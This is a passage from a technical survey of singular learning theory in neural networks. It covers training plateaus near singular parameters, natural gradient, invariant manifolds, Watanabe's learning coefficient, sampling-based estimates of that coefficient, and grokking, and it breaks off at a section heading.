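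However, a damped step depends on the coordinates, because the identity matrix measures Euclidean length. Damping also brings back the slowdown near the singular line. The gradient with respect to the gap $u$ is proportional to $u$ there, and the corresponding Fisher eigenvalue is proportional to $u^2$, so the damped step is proportional to $u/(ku^2+\delta)$ for some constant $k$. The step grows as the gap shrinks to $\sqrt{\delta/k}$, then falls toward zero as the gap shrinks further. A smaller $\delta$ therefore lets natural gradient keep its advantage closer to the line.

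### One block for each unit

The unit-wise approximation, which Kurita proposed in 1994 and Ollivier studied in detail, reduces the computation natural gradient needs. It keeps one block of the Fisher matrix for each unit's incoming weights and sets all other entries to zero. For the digit recogniser, the blocks have about 40 million entries in total, compared with 3 billion in the full matrix.

This is enough to speed up the motion along the singular line. The split $z$ depends on two weights that enter the same output unit, so that unit's block covers it. When the two hidden units are nearly equal, raising one of these weights and lowering the other by the same amount changes the output in proportion to $|u|$, which gives a Fisher eigenvalue proportional to $|u|^2$. On the plateau, the gradient in this direction is also proportional to $|u|^2$. Dividing the gradient by the eigenvalue gives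 a speed that does not vanish as the gap closes, whereas ordinary gradient descent moves $z$ at a speed proportional to $|u|^2$. The gap doesn't benefit in the same way, because it depends on the incoming weights of two different units.

Amari and colleagues conclude that the unit-wise method avoids singular regions about as well as full natural gradient. They also cite experiments by Ollivier in which the unit-wise method learned some symbol sequences better than the long short-term memory network, a standard architecture for sequences.

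### More than one output removes the attractor

The analysis so far applies to a network with one output. Adding hidden units doesn't change the result, according to Amari and colleagues, but adding outputs does.

With one output, the error signal that reaches each hidden unit differs only by a factor, the unit's output weight. At the best one-unit fit this signal is zero for both units, so gradient descent does not separate them. With two outputs, each hidden unit receives a sum of two signals, $q_1$ and $q_2$, weighted by its output weights. Suppose the hidden units' total weights to the two outputs are 2 and 1. The best one-unit fit then requires only that $2q_1+q_2=0$, which $q_1=1$ and $q_2=-2$ satisfy. If the first hidden unit has output weights $(1,1)$ and the second $(1,0)$, the first receives $1-2=-1$ and the second receives $1$. Gradient descent therefore moves their incoming weights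 in opposite directions, even when the gap between them is zero. The signals cancel for both units only in special cases, such as when each unit's output weights are in the ratio 2 to 1.

When the optimum lies off the singular region, training therefore passes the line at a nonzero speed. In a deep network, most hidden units send their output to many units in the next layer, which has the same effect as having several outputs. Amari and colleagues think this is why large networks do not suffer seriously from singularities. Their argument assumes that the shared coordinates have already settled, but with several outputs these coordinates need not evolve faster than the gap. The argument also requires a smooth S-shaped activation, so it does not cover ReLU networks.

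They tested the prediction on networks with 1,000 inputs and two hidden units, each learning to imitate a fixed network of the same shape. With one output, the two incoming weight vectors pointed in nearly the same direction for about the first 2,000 steps, and the loss plateaued. With two outputs, the vectors did not align, as predicted, but the loss still plateaued slightly. Amari and colleagues attribute this milder plateau to saddle points with very small curvature, which are common in high dimensions and can occur without redundant units. A plateau alone is therefore not evidence of a nearby singular point.

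### Plateaus depend on the input data

Yoshida and Okada (2020) note in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network* that plateaus seldom appear in recent deep learning. They trained small ReLU networks from 100 random starts on each of two data sets. Plateaus appeared on IRIS, a set of flower measurements with four inputs, but none were visible on the MNIST digits.

To explain the difference, Yoshida and Okada analysed a network with two hidden units that learns from one example at a time to imitate another network of the same shape. When there are many inputs, a few averages, such as the overlap between the two networks' weights, obey a closed set of differential equations. These equations depend on the data only through the eigenvalues of the input covariance matrix. They solved the equations numerically and defined a plateau as any period when the logarithm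 of the loss fell at less than half its final speed.

Yoshida and Okada first gave all the eigenvalues the same value. As this value decreased, the plateau became longer but lower, and its length grew faster than the reciprocal of the eigenvalue. In a linear network, by contrast, the learning time is exactly proportional to the reciprocal. The average eigenvalue is about 15.9 for IRIS and 0.112 for MNIST, so they suggest that MNIST may produce a plateau so long and low that nobody notices it. In a second experiment, they kept the average fixed and moved half the eigenvalues up and half down, and the plateau became shorter as the spread widened. Natural data such as photographs have eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude, which would tend to shorten plateaus in practice.

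The experiment fixed both output weights at 1, which kept $z$ at zero, so learning could not escape the plateau by $z$ drifting past $\pm1$, as it can in the Milnor attractor. The hidden units could separate only if $H$ had an eigenvalue that made the gap between them grow. The length of the plateau also depended on how close the starting weights were to symmetric, since identical units cannot separate.

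### Sampling noise can strengthen the trap

In Amari and colleagues' account, sampling noise carries a run along the singular line to the exit. Sato, Tsutsui and Fujiwara (2020) found in *Noise-induced degeneration in online learning* that this noise can have the opposite effect. They trained two tanh units without biases, one example at a time, on the target $2\tanh x-\tanh 4x$. If both incoming weights are positive, the optimum has output weights 2 and $-1$, so $|z|=3$, which is beyond the exit.

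The experiment used Gaussian inputs with variance 0.1 or 1 and trained from 100,000 random starting points for up to 100,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.1. With variance 1, the incoming weights in many runs came together by about step 10,000, and then the output weights did by about step 30,000. A substantial number were still trapped at the end. With variance 0.1, the trapping region disappeared.

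In the averaged equations, $z$ stops moving once the gap has closed. With random examples, the gap keeps fluctuating around zero, and Sato and colleagues show that these fluctuations shrink the difference between the output weights on average. The noise therefore pulls $z$ towards 0, away from the exits at $\pm1$. They conclude that averaged equations are not fully valid for learning from one example at a time. The trap is temporary, and the calculation uses approximations, such as a symmetric distribution for the gap.

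### Past the optimum and into overfitting

*Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (Maleknia and Sato, 2026) studies a model that shows both plateaus and overfitting. The network again has two tanh units without biases, but the target is $2\tanh x$. One unit can represent this target, so the best parameters are themselves singular. Maleknia and Sato drew 100 inputs from a standard Gaussian and trained on all of them for 2 million steps, once with exact labels and once with label noise of standard deviation 0.2.

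With both exact and noisy labels, the runs first approached a singular region and stayed on a plateau, then moved slowly through nearly optimal parameters. The two learning curves were almost identical early on, so the network fitted the noise only late in training. With exact labels, the training loss eventually fell again and the runs converged to the target. With noisy labels, the runs moved away from the target and settled at an overfitted solution, which was the same for every run up to exchanges and sign reversals. The plateau had two unstable directions and the nearly optimal region usually had only one, which is consistent with the slow training there.

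The runs cannot stop at the target because the true parameters are almost never a stationary point of the training loss, however small the label noise. At the true function, the residuals are exactly that noise, so the gradient of the loss is a combination of the Jacobian's rows weighted by it. Maleknia and Sato prove that this gradient is non-zero for almost every draw of the noise.

Maleknia and Sato also give a lower bound of $1-\exp\!\big(-(r/s-\sqrt n)^2/2\big)$ on the probability that the overfitted minimum is unique up to symmetries. Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $n$ is the number of examples, and every point within distance $r$ of the surface of achievable predictions has only one nearest point on that surface. The bound approaches 1 as the noise vanishes. They state that it also approaches 1 as $n$ grows, but that holds only if $r - s\sqrt n$ grows without limit.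 With 100 examples and a noise standard deviation of 0.2, the argument requires $r$ to be greater than 2. The claim that training passes through two saddle regions before reaching an attractor is based on the experiments and remains a conjecture in general.

The largest network trained in these four studies had 20 hidden units, so the studies give little direct evidence about how often modern networks slow down near singular points.

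### Sets that training cannot leave

Which part of the singular line attracts depends on the data, because the sign of $vH$ does. But there are some smooth sets of parameters that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, can't leave, whatever the data set and smooth loss. Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025) call these sets structural invariant manifolds in *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*.

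Such sets exist because the gradient of the loss is always a combination of the gradients $\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)$ at the training inputs. If these are tangent to the set for every possible $x$, so is the gradient of the loss. A reachable set contains every point one can get to from a given starting point by following such gradients, forwards or backwards, for various inputs. Zhao and colleagues prove that the invariant manifolds are exactly the smooth sets made up of complete reachable sets.

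A network with two exponential units, $a_1e^{w_1x}+a_2e^{w_2x}$, has only three invariant sets: the whole parameter space, the set where $a_1=a_2$ and $w_1=w_2$, and everything outside that set. The second comes from the symmetry that exchanges the two units. If the units are identical, they receive identical gradients and remain identical, so the network behaves like one with a single unit. Because the third set is also invariant, a run that starts in it can approach the second set but never reach it in finite time.

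For networks with one hidden layer and a typical smooth activation, Zhao and colleagues prove that every structural invariant manifold comes from a symmetry of this kind. With an odd activation such as tanh, there are also manifolds where two units have opposite weights or one unit's weights are all zero. In deeper networks, the symmetries still give invariant manifolds, but there may be others. If a model is linear in its parameters and its features are independent, its only structural invariant manifold is the whole parameter space. The theory requires smooth activations, so it does not cover ReLU.

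Zhao and colleagues show that two units with the same non-zero incoming weights are guaranteed to keep them equal only if their output weights are equal too. In the coordinates of Amari and colleagues, this is the single point $z=0$ on the singular line. Elsewhere on the line, some data sets would separate the units, so whether a plateau occurs there depends on the task. In the experiments of Sato and colleagues, sampling noise drove the runs to $z=0$. Noise cannot separate the units once their incoming and output weights are exactly equal, because every batch gives both units the same update.

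### Optimisers and continuous symmetries

Exchanging two units is a discrete symmetry. Networks also have continuous symmetries, such as rescaling a ReLU unit, and an optimiser may change the function differently from two parameter settings related by one of these. It changes the function in the same way if its update is equivariant, meaning that transforming the parameters and then taking a step gives the same result as taking the step and then transforming.

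Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead Directions*, argues that stochastic gradient descent is equivariant if it measures step length with a metric that the symmetry preserves. Gradient descent then follows the gradient on the quotient space described earlier. Adam is generally not equivariant, because it rescales each coordinate separately, and a continuous symmetry usually mixes coordinates or changes their scale.

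Two small models show the difference. The first is the product model with target 3, at the equivalent settings $(2,1)$ and $(20,\,0.1)$. The second predicts $y=(a_1b_1+a_2b_2)\,x$, and rotating the vectors $a$ and $b$ by the same angle leaves $y$ unchanged. It starts at $a=b=(1,\,0.1)$, or at the same vectors rotated by 45 degrees, with a target of 2.01. In each case the product is 1 below its target, and the table gives the product's first-order change divided by the learning rate. Adam's first step has the same size in every coordinate.

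| Equivalent settings | Gradient descent | Adam, first step | Natural gradient |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rescaled: $(2,1)$ and $(20,\,0.1)$ | 5 and 400 | 3 and 20.1 | 1 and 1 |
| Original and rotated by 45° | 2.02 and 2.02 | 2.20 and 2.83 | 1 and 1 |

Gradient descent is equivariant under the rotation, which preserves Euclidean length, but not under the rescaling, which changes it. Adam is equivariant under neither, although under the rescaling its results from the two equivalent settings differ far less than those of gradient descent. In both cases, natural gradient with the pseudo-inverse makes the same change to the function from equivalent settings.

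Adam can also move along a symmetry orbit, whereas the exact gradient is always orthogonal to it. Adam's first step from $(2,1)$ is $\eta\,(1,1)$, which has a component of $0.45\,\eta$ along the null direction $(2,-1)$.

Shirodkar constructs DDCAdam, which keeps Adam's general form but rescales the gradient so that the rescaling commutes with the symmetry. Its purpose is theoretical, because Shirodkar's predictions about how Fisher eigenvalues shrink as training approaches a singular point apply to equivariant optimisers and have no known closed form for ordinary Adam. Equivariance ensures that the function's path during training doesn't depend on which equivalent parameters represent it, but it does not by itself make training faster.

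## Degeneracy beyond second order: the learning coefficient

The Fisher matrix at a point describes only second-order changes in the predictions. It has a zero both for a parameter that never affects them and for one whose effect begins at a higher order. The earlier Gaussian with variance 1 and mean $a^2$ has a parameter whose effect begins at a higher order. If the true mean is zero, its divergence from the truth is $a^4/2$, compared with $a^2/2$ for a Gaussian with mean $a$. The quartic loss still confines the parameter, but less tightly. Keeping $a^4$ below 0.0001 requires $|a|<0.1$, while keeping $a^2$ below the same threshold requires $|a|<0.01$.

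Sumio Watanabe's learning coefficient accounts for these higher orders. From here on, $\lambda$ denotes this coefficient, following the usual notation, and $\mu$ denotes an eigenvalue.

### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

Let $K(\theta)$ be the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's, and take a parameter vector at which it is zero. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the parameters in a small ball around that point with $K\le\varepsilon$. If $K$ is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point, then as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero

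$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is a positive rational number and the multiplicity $m$ is a positive integer. A small $\lambda$ means that the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens, so many nearby parameters are almost as good as the best.

The condition $a^2\le\varepsilon$ holds on an interval of length $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, and $a^4\le\varepsilon$ on one of length $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so the learning coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4. If the Fisher matrix of a model with $P$ parameters has full rank, the low-loss region is nearly an ellipsoid whose axes are all proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=P/2$. One can therefore read $2\lambda$ as an effective number of parameters, in which the parameter of the loss $a^4$ counts as half. A smooth invertible change of parameters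 changes the Fisher eigenvalues but not $\lambda$, because it multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants.

The product model $y=abx$ has the loss $a^2b^2$, again without the factor of one half, when the true function is zero. In the square where $a$ and $b$ lie between $-1$ and 1, the area with $a^2b^2\le\varepsilon$ is

$$4\sqrt\varepsilon\,\big(1+\tfrac12\log(1/\varepsilon)\big),$$

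so $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$. At other points on the axes, such as $(1,0)$, the loss is close to $b^2$, so $\lambda$ is also 1/2 but $m=1$. The Fisher matrix has rank 0 at the crossing and rank 1 elsewhere on the axes, yet $\lambda$ is the same, because every ball around the crossing contains pieces of both axes. The crossing adds only the logarithm.

Unequal powers do change the exponent. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, considers losses of the form $a^{2k_1}b^{2k_2}$, for which $\lambda = 1/(2\max(k_1,k_2))$ at the crossing. A squaring unit with output $b(ax)^2$ has the loss $a^4b^2$ if the true function is zero, which gives $\lambda=1/4$. For every other true function, $\lambda=1/2$. The functions this unit can represent, $cx^2$ for any number $c$, form a line with no singular point, so the lower coefficient at $c=0$ comes entirely from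 how the parameters encode the function.

### Between half the rank and half the number of parameters

If the Fisher matrix at the point has rank $r$, then

$$\frac r2\;\le\;\lambda\;\le\;\frac P2.$$

The upper bound holds because $K$ has no linear term at its minimum and grows at most quadratically. The low-loss region therefore contains a ball with radius proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, whose volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{P/2}$. The lower bound comes from fixing the parameters along the null directions and varying the other $r$. In those $r$ dimensions $K$ curves upwards everywhere near the point, so $K\le\varepsilon$ confines them to a region with width at most proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$. This holds for every nearby value of the fixed parameters, so the total volume is at most a multiple of $\varepsilon^{r/2}$.

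The coefficient equals half the rank $r$ when the rank is constant nearby. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, proves this for networks with a power activation function and Gaussian output noise. By the constant-rank theorem, there are local coordinates in which the function depends on only $r$ coordinates. $K$ then lies between two positive multiples of the squared length of those $r$ coordinates, so $\lambda=r/2$ and $m=1$. For example, in the product model with a non-zero true product, the rank is 1 along the hyperbola, so $\lambda=1/2$.

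Where the rank drops, Graziani uses a tighter upper bound, $\lambda\le(P+r)/4$. In $P-r$ directions the output does not change to first order, so the loss grows at most as the fourth power of the displacement. Each of these directions contributes at most 1/4 to $\lambda$, and each of the others at most 1/2. The bound is exact for the loss $a^4$, with $P=1$ and $r=0$, and for the crossing in the product model, with $P=2$ and $r=0$. If continuous symmetries such as rescaling account for $g$ independent null directions at the point, one can replace $P$ by $P-g$.

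A singular point in the set of functions lowers $\lambda$ only if the rank drops there. The set may instead cross itself, where parameter vectors in different places give the same function and each has full rank apart from the symmetries. Graziani shows that such a crossing has the same $\lambda$ and $m$ as a typical function, because the neighbourhood of each parameter vector contains only one branch. In one network with eight dimensions left after removing the symmetries, the coefficient at a crossing is 4, half the number of dimensions.

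Exchanges of units do not affect $\lambda$ either, because a finite number of copies multiplies the volume by a constant. Continuous symmetries do. Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries and Singularities*, treat the query and key matrices of an attention head, which determine the positions it attends to and affect the output only through their product. If each matrix has $q$ rows and $k$ columns and the true product has rank $k$, then

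$$\lambda=\frac{2qk-k^2}{2}.$$

With $q=512$ and $k=64$, there are 65,536 parameters and 4,096 null directions, so $\lambda=30{,}720$. If the true product has rank below $k$, as it does when part of the head is enough to fit the data, the first-order calculation no longer determines $\lambda$. The smallest case is $q=k=1$ with true product zero, which is the crossing of the product model.

### Redundant hidden units

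A network with more hidden units than it needs can have a coefficient far below half its parameter count even where all the redundant units are small but free to become active. Suppose that $h$ tanh units with one input produce

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^h a_i\tanh(b_ix)=x\sum_i a_ib_i-\frac{x^3}{3}\sum_i a_ib_i^3+\cdots,$$

and that the true function is zero. At $a=b=0$ the Fisher matrix is zero, so the rank gives no useful lower bound. The loss is small only if $\sum a_ib_i$, $\sum a_ib_i^3$ and the later sums are all small, but when the incoming weights are small the later sums are small anyway.

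*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) turns this trade-off into a counting rule. For tanh, the rule starts with the number of incoming weights of the redundant units and subtracts the powers in the Taylor series (1, 3, 5 and so on) in order. It stops when nothing is left or when it has subtracted as many powers as the units have outgoing weights. The number of powers subtracted, including a fraction if only part of the last one fits, is an upper bound on $2\lambda$. Two redundant units with one incoming weight each give a total of 2, which covers the power 1 and a third of the power 3, so $2\lambda\le4/3$ and $\lambda\le2/3$.

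One can check this exponent directly. Most of the low-loss volume lies where both incoming weights have size about $\varepsilon^{1/6}$, a region whose area is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/3}$. There the cubic sum is small enough without further conditions, while the linear sum restricts one combination of the outgoing weights to a width proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/3}$. The product is $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. For larger networks the bound grows slowly:

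| Hidden units | Parameters | Half the parameters | Bound on $\lambda$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 5.00 |

If the true function needs some of the hidden units, those units contribute half the rank of the Fisher matrix to the learning coefficient, and the rule counts only the redundant units. With several inputs or outputs, there are more items at each level. Kurumadani's bound agrees with known exact values for networks with one input. With two or more inputs, the bound can be too high, as it is for some linear networks.

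### Watanabe's formulas for Bayesian learning

Bayesian learning begins with a prior density $\varphi(\theta)$ and multiplies it by the probability that each parameter vector assigns to the data. The free energy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model as a whole assigns to $n$ examples. Watanabe proved that for large $n$

$$\mathcal F_n=-\log\int\prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\,\varphi(\theta)\,d\theta=nL_n(\theta_0)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O_p(1).$$

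Here $\theta_0$ is a true parameter vector, $L_n(\theta_0)$ is its average loss on the data, and the last term stays bounded in probability. The coefficient is the smallest of the coefficients at the true parameter vectors. The formula assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, that the model contains this distribution, that the divergence is analytic, and that the prior is positive at the true parameters.

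The logarithmic terms follow from the volume formula. The data multiply the weight of a parameter vector by about $e^{-nK}$, so only parameters with $K$ below about $1/n$ keep most of their weight. Their prior probability is proportional to $V(1/n)$, and minus the logarithm of $V(1/n)$ is $\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n$ plus a constant.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard rule for choosing between models, replaces $\lambda$ by $P/2$. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) explain that this follows from approximating the posterior near its peak by a Gaussian. The Gaussian's width is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ in every direction, so each parameter adds $\tfrac12\log n$. The approximation fails along a null direction. For the product model with true function zero and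 a million examples, BIC gives a penalty of 13.8, whereas Watanabe's two logarithmic terms give 4.3. BIC can therefore reject a large singular model that accounts for the data better than a smaller one.

Watanabe also showed that the expected generalisation error of Bayesian prediction, measured as the divergence from the true distribution to the posterior-averaged prediction, is about $\lambda/n$. This is plausible because $\mathcal F_{n+1}-\mathcal F_n$ is the loss on the next example given the first $n$, and the free energy's $\lambda\log n$ term contributes $\lambda\log(n+1)-\lambda\log n$, or about $\lambda/n$, to that difference. With 1,000 examples, the product model has an error of about 0.0005, half that of a regular model with two parameters. The result applies to the posterior average and may not hold for a single trained network.

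We can compare different solutions by applying the same expansion to each region of parameter space separately. If two regions fit equally well, the one with the lower $\lambda$ eventually receives almost all the posterior probability, which *Patterning* (2026) calls internal model selection. Otherwise, the preference can reverse as data accumulate. Suppose one solution has a loss per example higher by 0.001 but a $\lambda$ lower by 5. Its disadvantage, $0.001n$, overtakes its advantage, $5\log n$, at about 54,500 examples, and the posterior then moves to the more accurate solution. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports that researchers have confirmed such jumps for Bayesian learning in small models, while the link to stages in gradient training remains conjectural.

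### Reading the order from the Fisher matrix nearby

At the minimum of $a^4$ the Fisher information is zero, but close to the minimum it is not. In *Dead Directions*, Shirodkar proves that the rate at which it decays reveals the order of the loss. Take a straight path that reaches a true parameter vector at $t=0$, and suppose that the divergence along it is $K\approx ct^{2k}$. The first non-zero term in the expansion of the log-probability is then some function $\ell_k$ of the observation times $t^k$, and $c=\tfrac12\mathbb E[\ell_k^2]$. Differentiating gives the score $k\,\ell_k\,t^{k-1}$, so the squared Fisher length of a unit vector $u$ along the path is

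$$u^\top F u\approx 2ck^2\,t^{2(k-1)}.$$

A plot of $\log(u^\top Fu)$ against $\log t$ has slope $2(k-1)$, which gives $k$. The direction contributes $1/(2k)$ to $\lambda$.

In the Gaussian with mean $a^2$, $K=\tfrac12a^4$ and the Fisher information is $4a^2$. It falls from 0.04 at $a=0.1$ to 0.0004 at $a=0.01$, a log-log slope of 2. This gives $k=2$ and a contribution of 1/4, matching the volume calculation. (The second derivative of $K$ is $6a^2$, not $4a^2$, because $K$ is the divergence from $a=0$, while the Fisher information is the curvature of the divergence from the current $a$.) Ordinary directions have slope 0 and contribute 1/2 each, so the loss $a^4+b^2$ has $\lambda=1/4+1/2=3/4$.

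In a numerical test on a linear network with $k=2$, Shirodkar measured a slope of 1.96, which gives a learning coefficient of 0.253 instead of 0.25. Tests on Gaussian mixtures were accurate to within a few per cent. The method needs no posterior sampling, but these tests set the distance $t$ by hand. During real training, the residuals also shrink, so estimating $F$ from loss gradients, as the empirical Fisher matrix does, can give the wrong slope even when the points fit a straight line well.

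The theorem also assumes a single degenerate direction, but the product model has two at its crossing. Along the diagonal $a=b$, the slope is 2, which would suggest a coefficient of 1/4, but the correct value is 1/2. Shirodkar treats such crossings by finding the order for each branch separately. Approaching either axis away from the origin gives $k=1$, so each branch gives 1/2, and the two equal values account for the multiplicity of 2. Even with one degenerate direction, the order may vary along the set of true parameters. In one two-parameter family, the path gives 1/6, while the full coefficient is 1/2.

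Measuring a known direction is also safer than taking the smallest eigenvalue. As two Gaussians in a mixture merge, the squared Fisher length of the direction that separates them shrinks as the square of the gap, as the theorem predicts. But when the mixture is uneven, two of the four eigenvalues shrink as the fourth and eighth powers of the gap, and none shrinks as the square, because different parameters come to have nearly the same effect.

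### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Exact calculation is out of reach for large networks. The algorithm of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues finds $\lambda$ for any polynomial loss, but only with two parameters. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced an estimate that explores the neighbourhood of a trained network at random. The local learning coefficient is Watanabe's coefficient at one chosen parameter vector $\theta^*$. To estimate it, one draws parameters from the density proportional to

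$$\exp\!\Big(-t\,L(\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}|\theta-\theta^*|^2\Big),\qquad \hat\lambda=t\,\big(\mathbb E[L(\theta)]-L(\theta^*)\big).$$

The usual choice is $t=n/\log n$. If $\gamma$ is negligible, the average excess loss is $1/(2t)$ for $a^2$ and $1/(4t)$ for $a^4$, so multiplying by $t$ recovers 1/2 and 1/4.

The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step moves down a gradient computed on a small batch, pulls the parameters slightly back towards $\theta^*$ and adds Gaussian noise. The strength of the pull, $\gamma$, determines how far the samples spread. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) sets $\gamma$ so that the samples cover the minimum but do not reach neighbouring minima.

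At a quadratic minimum, the estimate has a simple relation to the Fisher spectrum. If $L-L(\theta^*)=\tfrac12\sum_i\mu_i\theta_i^2$ in coordinates centred on $\theta^*$, the sampled density is Gaussian and

$$\hat\lambda=\frac12\sum_i\frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i+\gamma/t},$$

which is half the smoothed effective dimension at the scale $\gamma/t$. For the eigenvalues 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0, and $\gamma/t=0.01$, the estimate is 1.70, while the exact coefficient is 2. The exact coefficient counts every non-zero eigenvalue equally, however small. The estimate leaves out directions too weak to matter at the chosen scale, so for a large network the two may differ greatly.

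*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked the estimate as transformers trained in two learning settings. Changes in its trend divided training into stages, most of which coincided with interpretable changes in the networks' internal computation and behaviour. According to *From Global to Local* (2025), researchers have used such estimates in language models with up to 100 million parameters. A refined version, which varies only some of the weights or uses only some of the data, has helped show how attention heads specialise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that the estimate can distinguish networks trained under different settings even when their training losses are similar.

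### Errors in the estimates

A network in the middle of training is usually not at a minimum, so it is unclear which loss to subtract. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, trained five ReLU networks on the MNIST digits and compared three choices. The average results were:

| Epoch | Loss at the checkpoint | Lowest loss among the samples | Lowest loss sampled near the final network |
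|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −3,161 | 235 | 4,323 |
| 40 | 253 | 117 | 503 |
| 100 | 373 | 91 | 91 |

A true learning coefficient is never negative, but the estimate after one epoch is, because the samples had lower losses than the checkpoint. The direction of the trend also depends on the choice of baseline, since the first column rises during training while the other two fall.

Cai avoids the baseline by using $t^2$ times the variance of the loss, which has the same limit $\lambda$ under suitable conditions. Computing each loss on a small batch adds noise to the variance, and at epoch 40 this noise made up 77.5 per cent of the total. Cai evaluated several batches at each sampled parameter vector, estimated the noise from how much the batch losses differed, and subtracted it. In all five networks the corrected value rose between epochs 40 and 100, while the uncorrected one fell. The result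 still depended on how far the samples could spread. Cai treats it as a diagnostic at a chosen scale rather than a measurement of $\lambda$, because a sloping loss produces variance even when it has no curvature.

The average can approach its limit very slowly. Cai tested the losses $a^2$ and $a^2b^2$, which both have $\lambda=1/2$. For the second, with $t=10{,}000$ and a pull that let the samples spread about 2 units, the correct average at that $t$ is about 0.43. The gap from $1/2$ shrinks roughly as $1/\log t$, so reducing it to 0.01 would require a $t$ of about $10^{41}$. Langevin steps of finite size add their own bias, which raised the value for $a^2$ from 0.50 to 0.53. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note that the sampler is also not guaranteed to have converged. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) adds that the sampler is computationally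 expensive, since it needs many passes through the data to settle.

### Grokking as a change of solution

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but performs badly on new data for a long time before improving abruptly. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues interpret this as a move from a memorising solution with a higher $\lambda$ to a generalising one with a lower $\lambda$. Because both solutions have almost no training loss, Bayesian learning would favour the one with the lower $\lambda$.

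They studied networks of squaring units that learn to add two numbers modulo a prime $p$. Each number enters as a vector with a single 1 among $p$ entries, and there are $p$ outputs, so a hidden unit has $3p$ weights. One of its directions is a rescaling and changes nothing. At a typical solution with $h$ units, as long as $h$ is not too large, the coefficient is therefore

$$\lambda=\frac{h(3p-1)}{2}.$$

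For $p=23$ and 50 units, the formula gives $\lambda = 1{,}700$ for a network with 3,450 weights. It requires the units to be active and in general position, which makes the rank constant nearby. If a solution uses fewer distinct units, Cullen and colleagues replace $h$ with the number of distinct units, provided the solution is still locally smooth. Redundant units that a small change could activate would add to $\lambda$, as they do in the tanh network.

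In their experiments, estimates of the coefficient tracked the onset of generalisation and varied with the severity of grokking under different training settings. This supports the picture of competing solutions but doesn't explain the delay. Cullen and colleagues explicitly distinguish the ranking of solutions, which $\lambda$ provides, from when and whether training moves from one to the other, which the optimiser determines. The number of examples also stays fixed during grokking, so Watanabe's $n$ can't be interpreted as training time.

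### Does gradient training behave like Bayesian learning?

Watanabe's formulas describe a posterior-weighted average over all parameters, but gradient descent follows one path from one starting point and may never reach the region where the posterior is concentrated. In the discussion of the essay *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, one commenter called this distinction much more important than many people realise, and argued that without it there is no way to explain why networks that could learn modular addition sometimes memorise it. The essay does not make this objection, on the grounds that gradient descent is empirically quite similar to Bayesian sampling.

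A theoretical reply treats the noise of small batches as random motion. Cullen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size often resembles Langevin dynamics, which samples from a version of the posterior. Larsson asks where such dynamics go once they have reached zero loss. In the product model with loss $a^2b^2$, a path on the $a$ axis moves approximately as

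$$da=-\frac1a\,dt+\sqrt2\,dB,$$

where $B$ is a random walk in continuous time. The first term pulls the path towards the crossing, and the pull grows without limit as $a$ approaches zero. It exists because the valley around the axis widens near the crossing, so random sideways motion meets less resistance there. In the limit of small learning rates the path reaches the crossing and stops. With the loss $a^4b^2$, a path that starts on the $a$ axis, where $\lambda=1/2$, moves to the $b$ axis, where $\lambda=1/4$, and stays on it.

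Larsson's general result gives the candidate motion on each part of the zero-loss set, which is always towards lower $\lambda$ or, at equal $\lambda$, higher multiplicity. It does not prove that the full dynamics converge to this motion. It also requires an analytic loss and noise that is equally strong in every direction, whereas the noise from real batches depends on the gradients and is usually stronger in some directions than in others.

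With realistic amounts of data, even exact Bayesian learning may favour singular points only weakly. In the product model, the central square where $|a|$ and $|b|$ are at most 0.1 covers 1 per cent of the larger square used earlier. It contains 42 per cent of the low-loss area at a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ and 69 per cent at $10^{-12}$. The share approaches 100 per cent only logarithmically as the tolerance shrinks.

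*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises two related problems with the asymptotic formula of singular learning theory (SLT). The formula's errors can be very large at finite $n$ in a model with many parameters, and the formula requires the singularity to be exact. For example, adding a weak quadratic term to the quartic loss gives $a^4+0.0001\,a^2$, which has $\lambda=1/2$ because the quadratic term dominates close enough to zero. But above a tolerance of about $10^{-8}$, the quartic term dominates and the volume shrinks as if $\lambda$ were 1/4. With far fewer than 100 million examples, 1/4 therefore describes the model better than the true coefficient of 1/2.

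## Whether degeneracy explains generalisation

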